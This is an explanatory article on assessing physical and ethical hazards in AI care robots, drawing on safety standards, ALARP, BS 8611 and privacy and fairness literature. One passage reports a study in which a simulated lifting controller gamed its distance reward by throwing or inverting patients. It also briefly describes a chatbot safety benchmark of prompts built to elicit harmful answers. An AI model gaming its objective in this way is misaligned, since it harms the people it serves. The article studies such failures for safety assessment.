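# Ethical hazards and physical safety hazards in AI systems: how they differ and how they are assessed together

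## Hazard, harm and risk in safety engineering

Safety engineering tries to stop machines, vehicles and industrial plants from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), it spread as a specialist field between the 1950s and the 1980s, when industries such as nuclear power and aviation ran on simpler systems with largely fixed rules. The methods of that period are harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) for two reasons. A learned component can cause physical accidents in ways that older machines could not. It can also treat people unfairly, expose their private lives or take decisions away from them, and many writers now call the sources of such effects ethical hazards. Assessing both kinds of hazard together has to begin with the vocabulary and procedure that engineers developed for physical hazards.

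Consider a care robot in the home of an 82-year-old woman who lives alone. It lifts her from bed to chair, fetches her medicine and monitors her through cameras in case she falls ill. This robot is imaginary, but real robots have performed similar tasks. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled machine that prompts a New Hampshire man with dementia to eat, drink and exercise. Beijing Daily's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026) reports that a two-armed prototype with a maximum load of 90 kg moved an adult from a bed to a chair in a Beijing retirement community. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot called AIREC lift a 15 kg medical mannequin into a wheelchair without human intervention.

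### From hazard to harm

The usual reference for terms is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. The table lightly paraphrases its definitions of the main terms and applies each to the robot's lift.

| Term | Meaning | In the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The weight of the woman's body above a hard floor |
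| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard | She lies in the robot's arms, 80 cm up |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | One arm slips from under her back |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A broken hip |
| Risk | The combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be | How often a fall would injure her, and how badly |
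| Residual risk | The risk that remains after protective measures | The falls that still happen despite better grips and brakes |

The first four rows form a chain, and an engineer can break it at any link. If the robot holds a sack of flour above an empty floor, nobody is exposed to the hazard. If a woman slips from its arms while they are still over the mattress, a hazardous event has occurred, but she probably won't be injured. For this reason, ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has begun.

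ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Something can therefore be safe by this definition and still carry some risk. ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" as a label because readers take it for a guarantee, so they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

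Risk in this sense requires a probability that somebody can estimate, and often nobody can. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) distinguishes decisions under risk, such as a bet at roulette, from decisions under uncertainty, where the probabilities or even the possible outcomes are unknown. Suppose a shipbuilder calculates that a new ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would keep the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. This argument is important for AI because estimates of failure often rest on test data that may not resemble the conditions in which the system is used.

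### Four principles of safe design

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They found that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain how these methods work. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, applied the four categories to learned models. Each category is harder to satisfy in these models, and falling short in any of them can create a physical hazard.

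**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen cannot have a hydrogen fire, even if its spark guards fail. But designers can only remove a hazard if they know where it is. A deep neural network can reach high accuracy by exploiting accidental patterns in its training data, and nobody can identify those patterns by reading its millions of parameters. Suppose the care robot's vision model has learned to find a patient's back from images in which every patient wore a hospital gown. If the woman wears a loose dressing gown, the model may misjudge where her back is, and the robot's arms may close on cloth. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can interpret and inputs that are causally linked to the outcome. They argue that explaining an opaque model afterwards does not meet the principle, because the explanation is not the rule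 the model applies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still finds that AI research and development pay too little attention to safety in design.

**Safety reserves** are spare capacity. A safety factor is the ratio between the load at which a structure fails and the load it is meant to carry, and a safety margin is the difference between the two. Miller and colleagues give a maximum payload of about 35 kg for AIREC's arms, so with the 15 kg mannequin the factor is about 2.3 and the margin is about 20 kg. With a 60 kg woman the factor is below 0.6, so the robot should not attempt the lift.

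Engineers can't do this calculation for the model that locates her body, because its "load" is the difference between her bedroom and the training data, which has no unit. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) treats the margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance in the open world, which engineers can measure only after deployment. Varshney and Alemzadeh offer a way to design for it beforehand. In their method, θ stands for the unknown conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the average loss of model h under those conditions, and B(θ) for the loss of the best model possible if θ were known. The designer chooses the h with the smallest worst-case value of either R(h, θ) / B(θ) or R(h, θ) − B(θ). The ratio serves as a safety factor and the difference as a safety margin. Both protect only against the conditions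 the designer included in θ.

The AIREC experiments show how narrow such a reserve can be. In simulation, Miller and colleagues pushed the patient's chest at random moments with forces of 300 to 500 newtons, and the controller learned a tighter hold, which gave it a reserve against pushes of roughly that size. But the physical robot replayed recorded motions open-loop, without adjusting them to its sensor readings, so the demonstration provides no evidence that the reserve carries over to hardware.

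**Safe fail** means that a system remains safe when it stops working as intended. For example, a fuse melts and stops the current, and a train halts when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish passive safeguards like these, which fail into a safe state, from active ones, which are less reliable because they must first detect the problem. Both kinds require a safe state, and the care robot has none while it is holding the woman halfway between bed and chair. If it cuts the power, the arms may drop her, and if it freezes, she hangs in the air until somebody comes.

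The reject option is machine learning's version of the fuse. When a model's confidence is low, it withholds its prediction and passes the case to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh point to two weaknesses. Models commonly measure confidence by distance from the boundary between two classes, but that distance means very little in regions with no training data, so a model can be wrong there with high confidence. The handover also takes time. AIREC's controller issues commands 30 times a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each decision, too little time for a carer to take over a lift.

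**Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the machine's core function, such as audits, training and posted warnings. They depend on the machine staying the same and the user being instructed. An audit of a learned model covers only the version examined, and a later software update may change how a robot grips. ISO/IEC observe that employers can train workers and require them to use protective equipment, but that this might not happen in a home. Visitors to a home may also use the robot without having read the manual.

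### The steps of an assessment

A safety assessment applies these ideas in six steps: define the users and the use, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate each risk, reduce any risk that is not tolerable, judge what remains, and monitor. The first five follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, which repeats the process until each risk is tolerable. The sixth is needed because, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses, the work continues through the system's whole life. The example below takes the woman's fall during a lift through all six steps, using invented figures to show the arithmetic.

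The assessors write down who will use the robot, for what and where. In this case, the robot will lift a 60 kg woman with brittle bones eight times a day in one carpeted bedroom. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, recommends that AI developers adopt the operational design domain from automated driving, which describes the specific conditions under which a system should behave properly. Without such a description, the list of possible accidents has no end. The description also has to include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. For example, the woman may reach for her glasses during a lift or ask to be lifted from the bathroom floor.

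The definition also determines which standard applies. ISO (2014) covers personal care robots, including those that carry people. The draft of its successor, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for transporting people with service robots, so the maker of a lifting robot may have to look elsewhere for the most important requirements. The final version was in its approval phase in June 2026.

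*Hazard identification.* The hazard here is the raised body. It is harder to list the events that could make it fall, such as a grip in the wrong place, a muscle spasm, a motor too weak for the load, a power cut, or the robot tipping over. Engineers do this with structured methods such as HAZOP, FMEA and STPA, and they record the results in a hazard log, which tracks each hazard and any action taken on it.

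*Rating the risks.* Eight lifts a day make 2,920 a year. If the robot drops her once in 100,000 lifts, a single home can expect a fall about every 34 years, but a thousand homes can expect 29 falls a year. Severity is high, since a fall from 80 cm can break a brittle hip. ISO/IEC allow assessors to evaluate a risk by comparison with similar products, which here would naturally be human carers and mechanical hoists. The comparison should count injuries to carers as well as to the person being lifted, since Miller and colleagues describe bed-to-chair transfers as among the most physically hazardous tasks for care staff.

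The figure of one drop in 100,000 lifts is the weak point. By a standard statistical rule, a thousand lifts without a drop show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about one in 330. To support one in 100,000, the maker would need about 300,000 lifts without a drop, under conditions that match real bedrooms.

*Reduce them.* Engineers do not choose protective measures in any order they like. ISO/IEC rank them:

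1. Inherently safe design
2. Guards and protective devices
3. Information for users

This ranking is based on experience. Measures built into the product are likely to keep working, whereas guards fail or people bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. For the fall, the first rank would include a bed that lowers to the height of the chair, so that the robot slides her across and hardly lifts her. The second would include brakes that lock the arms when the power fails, and a sensor that stops the lift before her body leaves the mattress if the grip is poor. The third is a card by the bed asking her to keep her arms folded. The card cannot make up for missing brakes, because ISO/IEC rule out information as a substitute for higher-ranked measures.

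Each measure needs its own check because it can reduce one risk and create another. A strap across the chest prevents the fall but may restrict her breathing. A camera that checks the grip also films her in her nightclothes, which is an ethical hazard.

Suppose these measures bring the rate down to one drop in a million lifts, or about three a year across the thousand homes. Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the usual scheme, which divides risk into three regions. Risk in the top region is unacceptable, and risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable. Risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

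ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British law, and is explained in *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The party responsible may stop only when that sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. ALARP can therefore require a measure whose costs exceed its benefits, unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the larger the risk, the greater the disproportion must be before the party may stop. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

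A second, independent set of brakes might cost £400 per robot and prevent nine in ten of the remaining drops. Over ten years, a thousand robots would cause about 29 drops without the extra brakes and 3 with them. The brakes would cost £400,000 in total, or about £15,000 for each drop prevented, and no manufacturer could call that grossly disproportionate to a broken hip. Keeping a second robot on standby in every home, at £40,000 each, would cost more than £13 million for each of the last three drops, so the manufacturer would have a case for not doing it.

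Most ALARP decisions do not need such calculations. Inspectors compare the measures in place with recognised good practice. A new technology may lack relevant good practice, in which case HSE expect people to follow whatever exists as far as it applies and to assess any further measure from first principles. Learned lifting controllers are now in that position. HSE are revising their ALARP guidance for inspectors, but said in 2025 that they do not intend to change the principles of the underlying tolerable-risk framework.

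The accepted risk needs monitoring and an owner, a person or body accountable for the decision. Feakins and colleagues say this "risk owner" either accepts a residual risk or commits more resources to it. For the fall, the owner would want reports of every slip and halted lift, since near misses are far more common than broken hips and show sooner whether the estimated rate was right. A change in the woman's weight or an update to the grip software should prompt a reassessment. So should a better brake coming onto the market, because the level of risk considered tolerable changes with technology and knowledge. The incident reports also provide evidence for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

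### Malfunction, and harm without malfunction

The same fall can happen in two quite different ways. In the first, a force sensor in the robot's left hand breaks, the controller receives a false reading, and the hand opens. In the second, every part works, including the camera, which delivers a sharp image, and the processor, which runs the software correctly, but the vision model labels a folded blanket as the woman's shoulder. One arm lifts the blanket, and she rolls out of the robot's other arm.

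Functional safety deals with failures such as a broken sensor. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes a typical system in which a sensor detects a dangerous condition such as overspeed, and electronics then bring the machine into a safe state, for instance by removing power from a motor. Because the protective system can itself fail, designers add self-checks and a second means of switching off, and they estimate how likely the protection is to work on demand. Such estimates suit hardware, which wears out at measurable rates. Khlaaf points out that software failures are instead systematic, meaning that they follow from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do.

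The blanket case falls under a newer idea, the safety of the intended functionality, which the car industry covers in ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) defines the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification or limits in how well the system performs. An earlier version, ISO's *Road vehicles*, explicitly left faults to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, and concentrated on functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms for an accurate picture of their surroundings. ISO 21448 does not bind the maker of a care robot, which is not a road vehicle, but the distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies still applies.

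The blanket example shows a limit of performance, whereas Miller and colleagues describe a gap in the specification. They trained a simulated baseline controller whose reward for transport depended only on how close the patient's body came to the goal. In the harder of two transfer tasks, only one of five training runs succeeded. Another carried the patient upside down by the ankles, two launched the patient into the air, and one flipped the body through a full circle. Nothing had malfunctioned, since throwing a person towards a wheelchair does reduce the distance to it. Their own method withheld the transport reward whenever the robot's body was too far from the patient's, and supplied a rough path for the patient to follow. With these changes, every run carried the patient in much the same way.

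Khlaaf distinguishes safety from meeting the designer's intent, because a system can do harm while meeting even a well-meant specification. Such harm needs different remedies from component failure. A second force sensor protects against the failure of the first, but if a second camera feeds the same vision model, the model will most likely be misled by the same blanket and misidentify the shoulder again. The maker therefore has to retrain the model, rewrite the specification or narrow the conditions under which the robot may lift.

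## What makes a hazard ethical

When the care robot's camera films the woman in her nightclothes, it does no harm by ISO/IEC's definition, because her body, her property and the environment are all intact. ISO 13482, the main standard for personal care robots, covers hazards from battery charging, robot motion and wrong autonomous decisions, but no ethical hazards, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). The British Standards Institution (BSI) addressed this gap in 2016 with BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, which it revised in 2023. In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues try the guide out on an imaginary robot teddy bear and call BS 8611 almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics.

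### The British standard

BSI took their vocabulary from safety engineering and changed what counts as harm. Winfield and colleagues quote these definitions from the 2016 edition:

- Ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise" people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment.
- An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm.
- Ethical risk is how probable ethical harm is, given the "frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard".

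BSI's definition of an ethical hazard is ISO/IEC's definition of a hazard with the word "ethical" added, but its definitions of harm and risk differ from theirs more than they seem to. ISO/IEC define harm as the damage itself, while BSI's phrase "anything likely to compromise" well-being also covers things that come before the damage, such as a camera. BSI's definition of risk uses the severity of the exposure, whereas ISO/IEC's uses the severity of the harm. An assessor who wants to rate physical and ethical hazards in one table has to choose between these definitions. It is simpler to keep ISO/IEC's definition of risk and add ethical harms to the list.

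The core of the guide is a four-page table of 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. For each hazard, the table lists the associated risk, ways to reduce it and ways to check that the reduction works. The societal hazards include deception, loss of trust, infringement of privacy, addiction and loss of employment. The guide is advisory, and *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade press article, points out that manufacturers cannot claim to comply with it.

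According to the abstract of the 2016 edition of BSI's BS 8611, which StandICT.eu reproduces, physical hazards imply ethical ones because most physical hazards cause fear and stress. A woman who has once slipped in the robot's arms may dread every later lift, even if she landed on the mattress. The 2016 edition also has a subclause on perceived harm, since people who believe that a robot is dangerous are frightened whether or not they are right. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) keeps the inference from physical to ethical hazards and counts safety features as part of ethical design, but leaves safety requirements to other standards.

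The inference is weaker than it looks, because a hairline crack in the robot's arm frightens nobody until somebody finds it. If the crack counts as an ethical hazard because it may injure the woman and the injury would distress her, then almost anything that can hurt a person is an ethical hazard, and the term no longer separates one group of hazards from another. BSI's wording also varies on the environment, which ISO/IEC already include in harm. The proposal for the revision, BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, listed environmental hazards among the ethical hazards to be considered in addition to physical ones, while the summary of the finished standard mentions only psychological and social hazards. Classifying a hazard by each harm it can lead to is more practical. The robot's lift is then a physical hazard because the woman may break a hip, and also an ethical one because she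 may come to live in fear of it.

### Duties between people

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) find BSI's definitions too narrow in a different respect. BSI define ethical risk through harm and so emphasise consequences, yet many ethical theories also condemn acts that ignore people's rights, even when no harm follows. One of their examples is a reckless driver who hits nobody. The driver may have wronged other people on the road without harming them. Conversely, if a carefully built robot bruises the woman's arm in a lift she agreed to, it has harmed her, though perhaps nobody has wronged her.

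BSI could reply that every violation of a right damages psychological or social well-being, which would make every wrong a harm. Douglas and colleagues cite the writer Reid Blackman's warning that this argument hides cases in which one occurs without the other. They instead define an ethical risk as the possibility that one stakeholder in an AI system will fail in an ethical responsibility towards another. Stakeholders are the people and groups who can affect the system or be affected by it. Douglas and colleagues assume that only humans are moral agents, so the robot cannot fail in a duty, but its manufacturer can.

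Douglas and colleagues identify the duties by asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. For the lift, the manufacturer decides, while the woman both benefits and bears the risk, which they call a paternalist relationship. If the robot might knock over her visiting grandson in the hall, the manufacturer decides and profits while the boy only bears the risk, so the relationship is a negative externality. In both cases somebody depends on the manufacturer's decision, and this dependence becomes domination when no effective rule or procedure limits the manufacturer's power. Their example of domination is robotaxis. The developer is accountable to the passengers, who chose to ride, but other people on the same streets made no such choice and can stop the service only by campaigning to make it illegal.

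For BSI, a hazard is ethical because of the type of damage it can cause, whereas for Douglas and colleagues it is ethical because of a relationship between people. A manufacturer who skips the tests on the lifting brakes creates an ethical risk in their sense, even though the likely result is a broken hip. Their account is good at showing who is accountable for a risk, but it doesn't list what an assessor should look for, and it covers almost any neglected physical risk. If we add its idea of a wrong to BSI's definition, an ethical hazard is a potential source of harm or wrong to psychological, social or environmental well-being or to rights.

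### The groups in a chatbot benchmark

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. The benchmark sorts hazards in yet another way, into 12 categories. Its official test has 1,000 prompts for each category, 12,000 in total, designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers.

| Group | What puts a hazard in it | Categories |
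|---|---|---|
| Physical | The answer could encourage or enable physical harm | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Physical harm is unlikely, but the answer may encourage crime or do other harm to individuals or society | Intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy |
| Contextual | The answer is harmful in some settings and harmless in others | Specialised advice, sexual content |

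These groups do not match the division between physical and ethical hazards. Arson counts as nonphysical because it is listed as a nonviolent crime, although fires kill people. Medical advice counts as contextual, although a wrong dose can injure. The benchmark does not test whether such advice is correct, and an answer passes if it includes a disclaimer. The contextual group is still useful for robots, because whether a function is a hazard often depends on the setting. A bedroom camera may be welcome to a woman who is afraid of falling but not to her overnight guest.

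The benchmark also omits much of what BS 8611 covers. Its privacy category covers only non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address or a bank account number. It does not test for bias. MLCommons explains that testing for bias requires a longer context or repeated interactions, while the benchmark examines one prompt and one answer at a time. For a future version, a working group is testing a method that compares the sentiment of answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in gender.

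### Are these just engineering failures?

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that much of the AI ethics literature mislabels ordinary failures as ethical ones. When Tesla's Autopilot did not recognise a truck and the driver died, the system failed a safety requirement but made no ethical choice. Sifakis reserves "ethical violation" for decisions that knowingly break moral norms. On this view, a privacy breach is a security failure, as it always was in traditional systems. Unfairness can also be purely technical. A process scheduler, which allocates a computer's processing time, may treat some processes unfairly, but calling it unethical would be absurd.

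Neither BSI nor Douglas and colleagues require the system to choose anything for a hazard to be ethical. Sifakis is right that a machine's output does not prove it has bad intentions, but also holds developers and operators responsible for the harm. The privacy example only covers leaks. The woman could also lose her privacy while the access controls work as designed, if her son-in-law watched the bedroom camera with a valid password that the manufacturer issued to him as a family contact. The scheduler is a poor comparison because computer processes have no interests. If the same program decided which of two residents the robot helped first, and one of them always had to wait, that resident would have a real complaint.

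### Fairness, privacy and autonomy in the home

The chain from hazard to harm works for all three of these concerns. The table gives one illustration of each.

| | Hazard | Hazardous situation | Harm | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A speech model that learned mostly from clear speech | People with slurred speech rely on it to ask for help | They get slower and poorer help than other users | Users with slurred speech, for example after a stroke |
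| Privacy | A bedroom camera and its stored recordings | The camera runs while the woman dresses, and other people can open the recordings | She feels watched, or somebody uses the recordings against her | The woman and her visitors |
| Autonomy | A daily routine that starts before she asks | She lives with it for months and has little other help | She loses the ability to manage her day, or her say in it | The woman, and relatives who have to step in |

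Suppose the robot understands 97% of spoken requests from most users but only 85% from users who have had a stroke. At 40 requests a day, most people have to repeat themselves about once, and a stroke survivor six times. Some of those requests will be for water or the toilet. If the 82-year-old speaks clearly, nothing that happens in her home will reveal the problem. The disparity can arise without the manufacturer intending it or reasoning badly. According to the Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, an action can be discriminatory solely because of its effect on a protected class of people, even if the evidence behind it is conclusive. Hiding each user's medical history from the model would not help, since the slurred speech would remain.

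*The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011) divides privacy harm into subjective and objective harm. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, with the anxiety, embarrassment or fear that it brings. The woman suffers it if she starts dressing in the bathroom to avoid the camera, and she would suffer it even with the camera off, as long as she believed it was on. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. An insurer who obtained the record of her stumbles and raised her premium would harm her in this way, even if she had never minded the camera. Her initial consent is not enough, because she may grow so used to the monitoring that she forgets about it. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) considers this possibility in its analysis of ethical hazards in an assistive robot called Ari. A visiting nurse may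 never have known about the monitoring.

Menon and colleagues also considered how a helpful robot could erode a person's abilities. If Ari always sets up the video calls, the user may lose the skill or the initiative to do it herself. If it always suggests when to stretch, she may stop recognising stiffness in her own body. Five researchers imagined these scenarios in a workshop, so the scenarios don't show how often such losses occur, but they apply readily to the care robot. If it brings the woman her pills at eight every day, after a year she may not know which pill to take when the robot is away for repair.

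A person's autonomy can also suffer while her abilities stay the same. The Council of Europe considers that a system fails to respect a person's autonomy when it steers her towards a choice that puts a third party's interests above her own. Suppose the robot suggests half past eight because the company's remote supervisors are least busy then. The suggestion serves the company, even though the woman is capable of choosing her own time.

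### Differences of degree

Several features seem to distinguish these cases from a fall during a lift, and they can make ethical hazards harder to assess. Engineers have already encountered most of these features in classical safety.

The most obvious test, whether the harm is bodily, does not separate ethical hazards from safety hazards. An oil spill that injures nobody is still a harm by ISO/IEC's definition, and Feakins and colleagues report that safety assurance deals with physical, environmental and, increasingly, some psychological harm, though how far it should extend is disputed. Ethical hazards can also end in bodily injury. If the robot does all the lifting, the woman's legs will weaken, which makes a fall more likely. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose biased output counts as critical because the discrimination may cause physical or mental injury to several people.

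Both ethical and physical harm often arise while a system works as intended. The controller that threw simulated patients towards a wheelchair was maximising the reward its designers had written. A circular saw cuts fingers by the same action that cuts wood, just as the bedroom camera intrudes by the same action that detects a fall. *Unsafe at any AUC* states the general principle that a system that causes harm is unsafe at any level of performance. The car industry once resisted this idea with the slogan of the "three E's" (engineering, education and enforcement), which presented safety as a problem outside the vehicle and drew attention away from its design.

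Physical safety hazards can also harm people who never use the system. ISO/IEC's definition covers injury to people whether or not they use the product. A chemical plant can poison a town where nobody buys its chemicals, and most pedestrians hit by a car have no connection with its owner. The nurse who appears in the robot's recordings is in the same position. Her lack of choice matters morally, but it doesn't distinguish her case from the pedestrian's, who had no choice either.

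Some ethical harms build up slowly, but so do some physical ones, such as cancer that appears decades after a worker inhales asbestos, or back injuries in carers who lift patients by hand. Loss of autonomy may also affect the victim's ability to notice it. In one scenario from Menon and colleagues, Ari wrongly concludes that the user feels lonely, and the user begins to doubt her own feelings. The Council of Europe describes wider "transformative effects", subtle shifts in how people understand and organise the world that may look neutral at first. A physical hazard can also impair the victim's awareness of it, as when a pilot who is short of oxygen loses the judgement needed to recognise the shortage. Aircraft have cabin-pressure warnings for this reason, but no instrument measures a person's confidence in her own wishes nearly as well.

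People disagree about how bad an ethical harm is. A bedroom camera may humiliate one woman but comfort her neighbour. Menon and colleagues point out that a robot's invitation to socialise may be unwelcome to someone whose culture has customs of temporary seclusion. According to the trade-press article on BS 8611, validating a robot's ethics could produce different outcomes with different users. People also disagree about physical risks, such as those of nuclear power, and consent can change whether a bodily injury is wrong. For example, a surgeon's incision would be a serious assault if the patient had not agreed to it.

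Nearly everyone agrees that a broken hip is bad for the person who has it, and the argument is about how much to spend on preventing it. People may disagree about whether the camera does any harm at all. This difference is large but still one of degree, and engineers cannot settle the disagreement about the camera without asking the people who will live with the robot.

### Differences of kind

Unfairness may show only in group statistics, but the same is true of some physical harms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 workers at a factory develop a cancer that would normally affect 10 of them. A chemical at the factory probably caused about 20 of the cases, but no doctor can say which ones.

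The statistics differ in whether the harm they measure depends on a comparison between people. Each additional cancer harms a worker, however healthy or sick everyone else is. The stroke survivor's six failed requests a day are a nuisance in themselves, but they are unfair only because other users have about one. If the manufacturer made the robot misunderstand 15% of everybody's requests, the unfairness would disappear by that measure, but the stroke survivors would be no better off and everyone else would be worse off. An assessor who rates harms one person at a time will miss unfairness because it only shows up when people are compared.

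Ethical hazards also differ in kind from physical ones because a person can be wronged without being injured. Suppose a technician at the manufacturer watches the woman undress through the bedroom camera every night for a month, keeps no recording and tells nobody. She dies years later without finding out. The philosopher David Boonin (2017) discusses a similar real case. Gerald Foos, who owned a motel in the Denver area, reportedly spied on his guests for decades and insisted that this was harmless because they didn't know about it.

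Common definitions of harm partly support Foos. The woman does not feel watched and nobody uses the information against her, so her case fits neither of Calo's categories. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) adopts a definition of harm as adverse lived experience resulting from a system's use, and she has no such experience. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* considers secret nude photographs that a stranger in a remote country sees before they are destroyed. It concludes that the invasion does the subject no practical harm, although she might be distressed to learn of it.

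An essay in The Point identifies two assumptions behind the doubt that an undiscovered intrusion like the technician's can harm anyone. One is that a violation people never discover does not meaningfully affect their lives, and the other is that privacy is valuable only as a means to other things. Anyone who values privacy for its own sake will reject the second assumption. They might say that the technician wronged the woman without harming her, or that he harmed her by defeating her interest in not being watched. Either way, examining or interviewing her would not reveal what was bad about the intrusion.

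The closest case in classical safety is the reckless driver who hits nobody. Engineers take near misses seriously because the next one may kill somebody, and the driver wrongs other people by exposing them to that danger. The same driving on an empty private track wrongs no one. The technician's act, however, is wrong even if there is no chance that she will find out.

The hazard log has to record the technician's unauthorised viewing itself as the thing to prevent, and must not rate it lower because the woman might never find out. If an assessor instead used an ordinary risk table to estimate how likely she is to find out and how upset she would be, deleting the camera's access logs would reduce the estimated risk, and better concealment would count as a protective measure.

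## Which harms a safety assessment should cover

Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether something like the technician's viewing belongs in a safety assessment. The answer determines who looks for a hazard, which methods they use and who has to accept the remaining risk. The four main positions are that safety should cover only physical harm, that it should also cover psychological harm, that it is one part of ethics, and that it should cover any loss the people affected will not accept.

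### Keeping safety physical

Many engineers still work within the traditional boundary. In 2026, for example, Feakins and colleagues defined safety-critical systems as those whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or environmental damage. Fearnley and colleagues want to widen this boundary, but they explain well why it has lasted. Almost everyone agrees that physical injury is bad, so a regulator can act against it without taking a political side. Injuries are also easier to observe and count than most other harms, and freedom from injury is what people usually mean by "safe". Supporters of the traditional boundary can still care about privacy and fairness, but they want others to assess them with different methods.

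Some writers worry that "safety" will become a name for every value. In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), the legal philosopher John Tasioulas observed that the declaration stretched safety from threats to life and limb to human rights and the UN's development goals, "Pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, compares this to requiring OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. No single agency or profession could do all of that, and Albergotti fears that work on preventing bioweapons would suffer if it got caught up in political fights over the ethnic diversity of AI-generated images.

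Tasioulas only partly supports this argument, because he also hoped the stretching of the word meant that governments had recognised an exclusive focus on existential risk as too narrow. In the same set of comments, Brent Mittelstadt, another Oxford professor, criticised the summit for defining safety too narrowly, around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. That two experts found the same summit's idea of safety too wide and too narrow shows that the word is vague, but it doesn't settle where the boundary should be.

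The OSHA comparison also depends on another body covering what OSHA leaves out. In the US, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission does this for workplace discrimination. The care robot has no obvious equivalent, since the main standard for such robots omits ethical hazards and BS 8611 is only advisory. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replies in Albergotti's article that early work on AI safety always used a broad definition, and that the people who want a narrow one are the ones changing it. When the US and UK began to treat AI safety mainly as a security matter in early 2025, experts warned that a narrow definition might leave out bias, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025).

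Separate assessments can also find problems too late to fix easily. The camera that checks the robot's grip helps to prevent falls but reduces privacy, and a purely physical assessment would record only the first effect. By the time an ethics team objected, the manufacturer might already be relying on the camera to show that the lift is safe. The two teams could exchange their lists of harms earlier, but they would then be doing much of a joint assessment.

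### Adding psychological harm

Fearnley and colleagues would extend safety to psychological harm but not to systemic harm. By systemic harm they mean broad damage that goes beyond individuals to communities, institutions or ecosystems, such as entrenched racial discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. They are responding to bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which listed systemic discrimination as relevant to safety.

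Their main argument is that existing assessment methods cannot handle systemic harms. These harms can take many years to develop, depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as the AI system, and may be impossible to detect in a model's individual outputs. Suppose a town council cuts its home-care staff because so many residents have care robots, and isolated people then lose their only regular visitor. No test of the robot would predict this, because it depends on the council's budget and on how many people buy robots. Fearnley and colleagues also raise Tasioulas and Albergotti's concern that safety engineers would have to take on problems outside their expertise.

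Psychological harm happens to particular people, and clinicians have ways to measure it. Fearnley and colleagues point to better mental health data and scales for assessing distress. They expect engineers to work with mental health specialists, much as engineers sought outside help when safety evaluations began to include environmental damage. Engineers already study mental overload and fatigue, but mostly because a tired or distracted pilot may crash. Fearnley and colleagues want psychological harm to count even when nobody is physically hurt.

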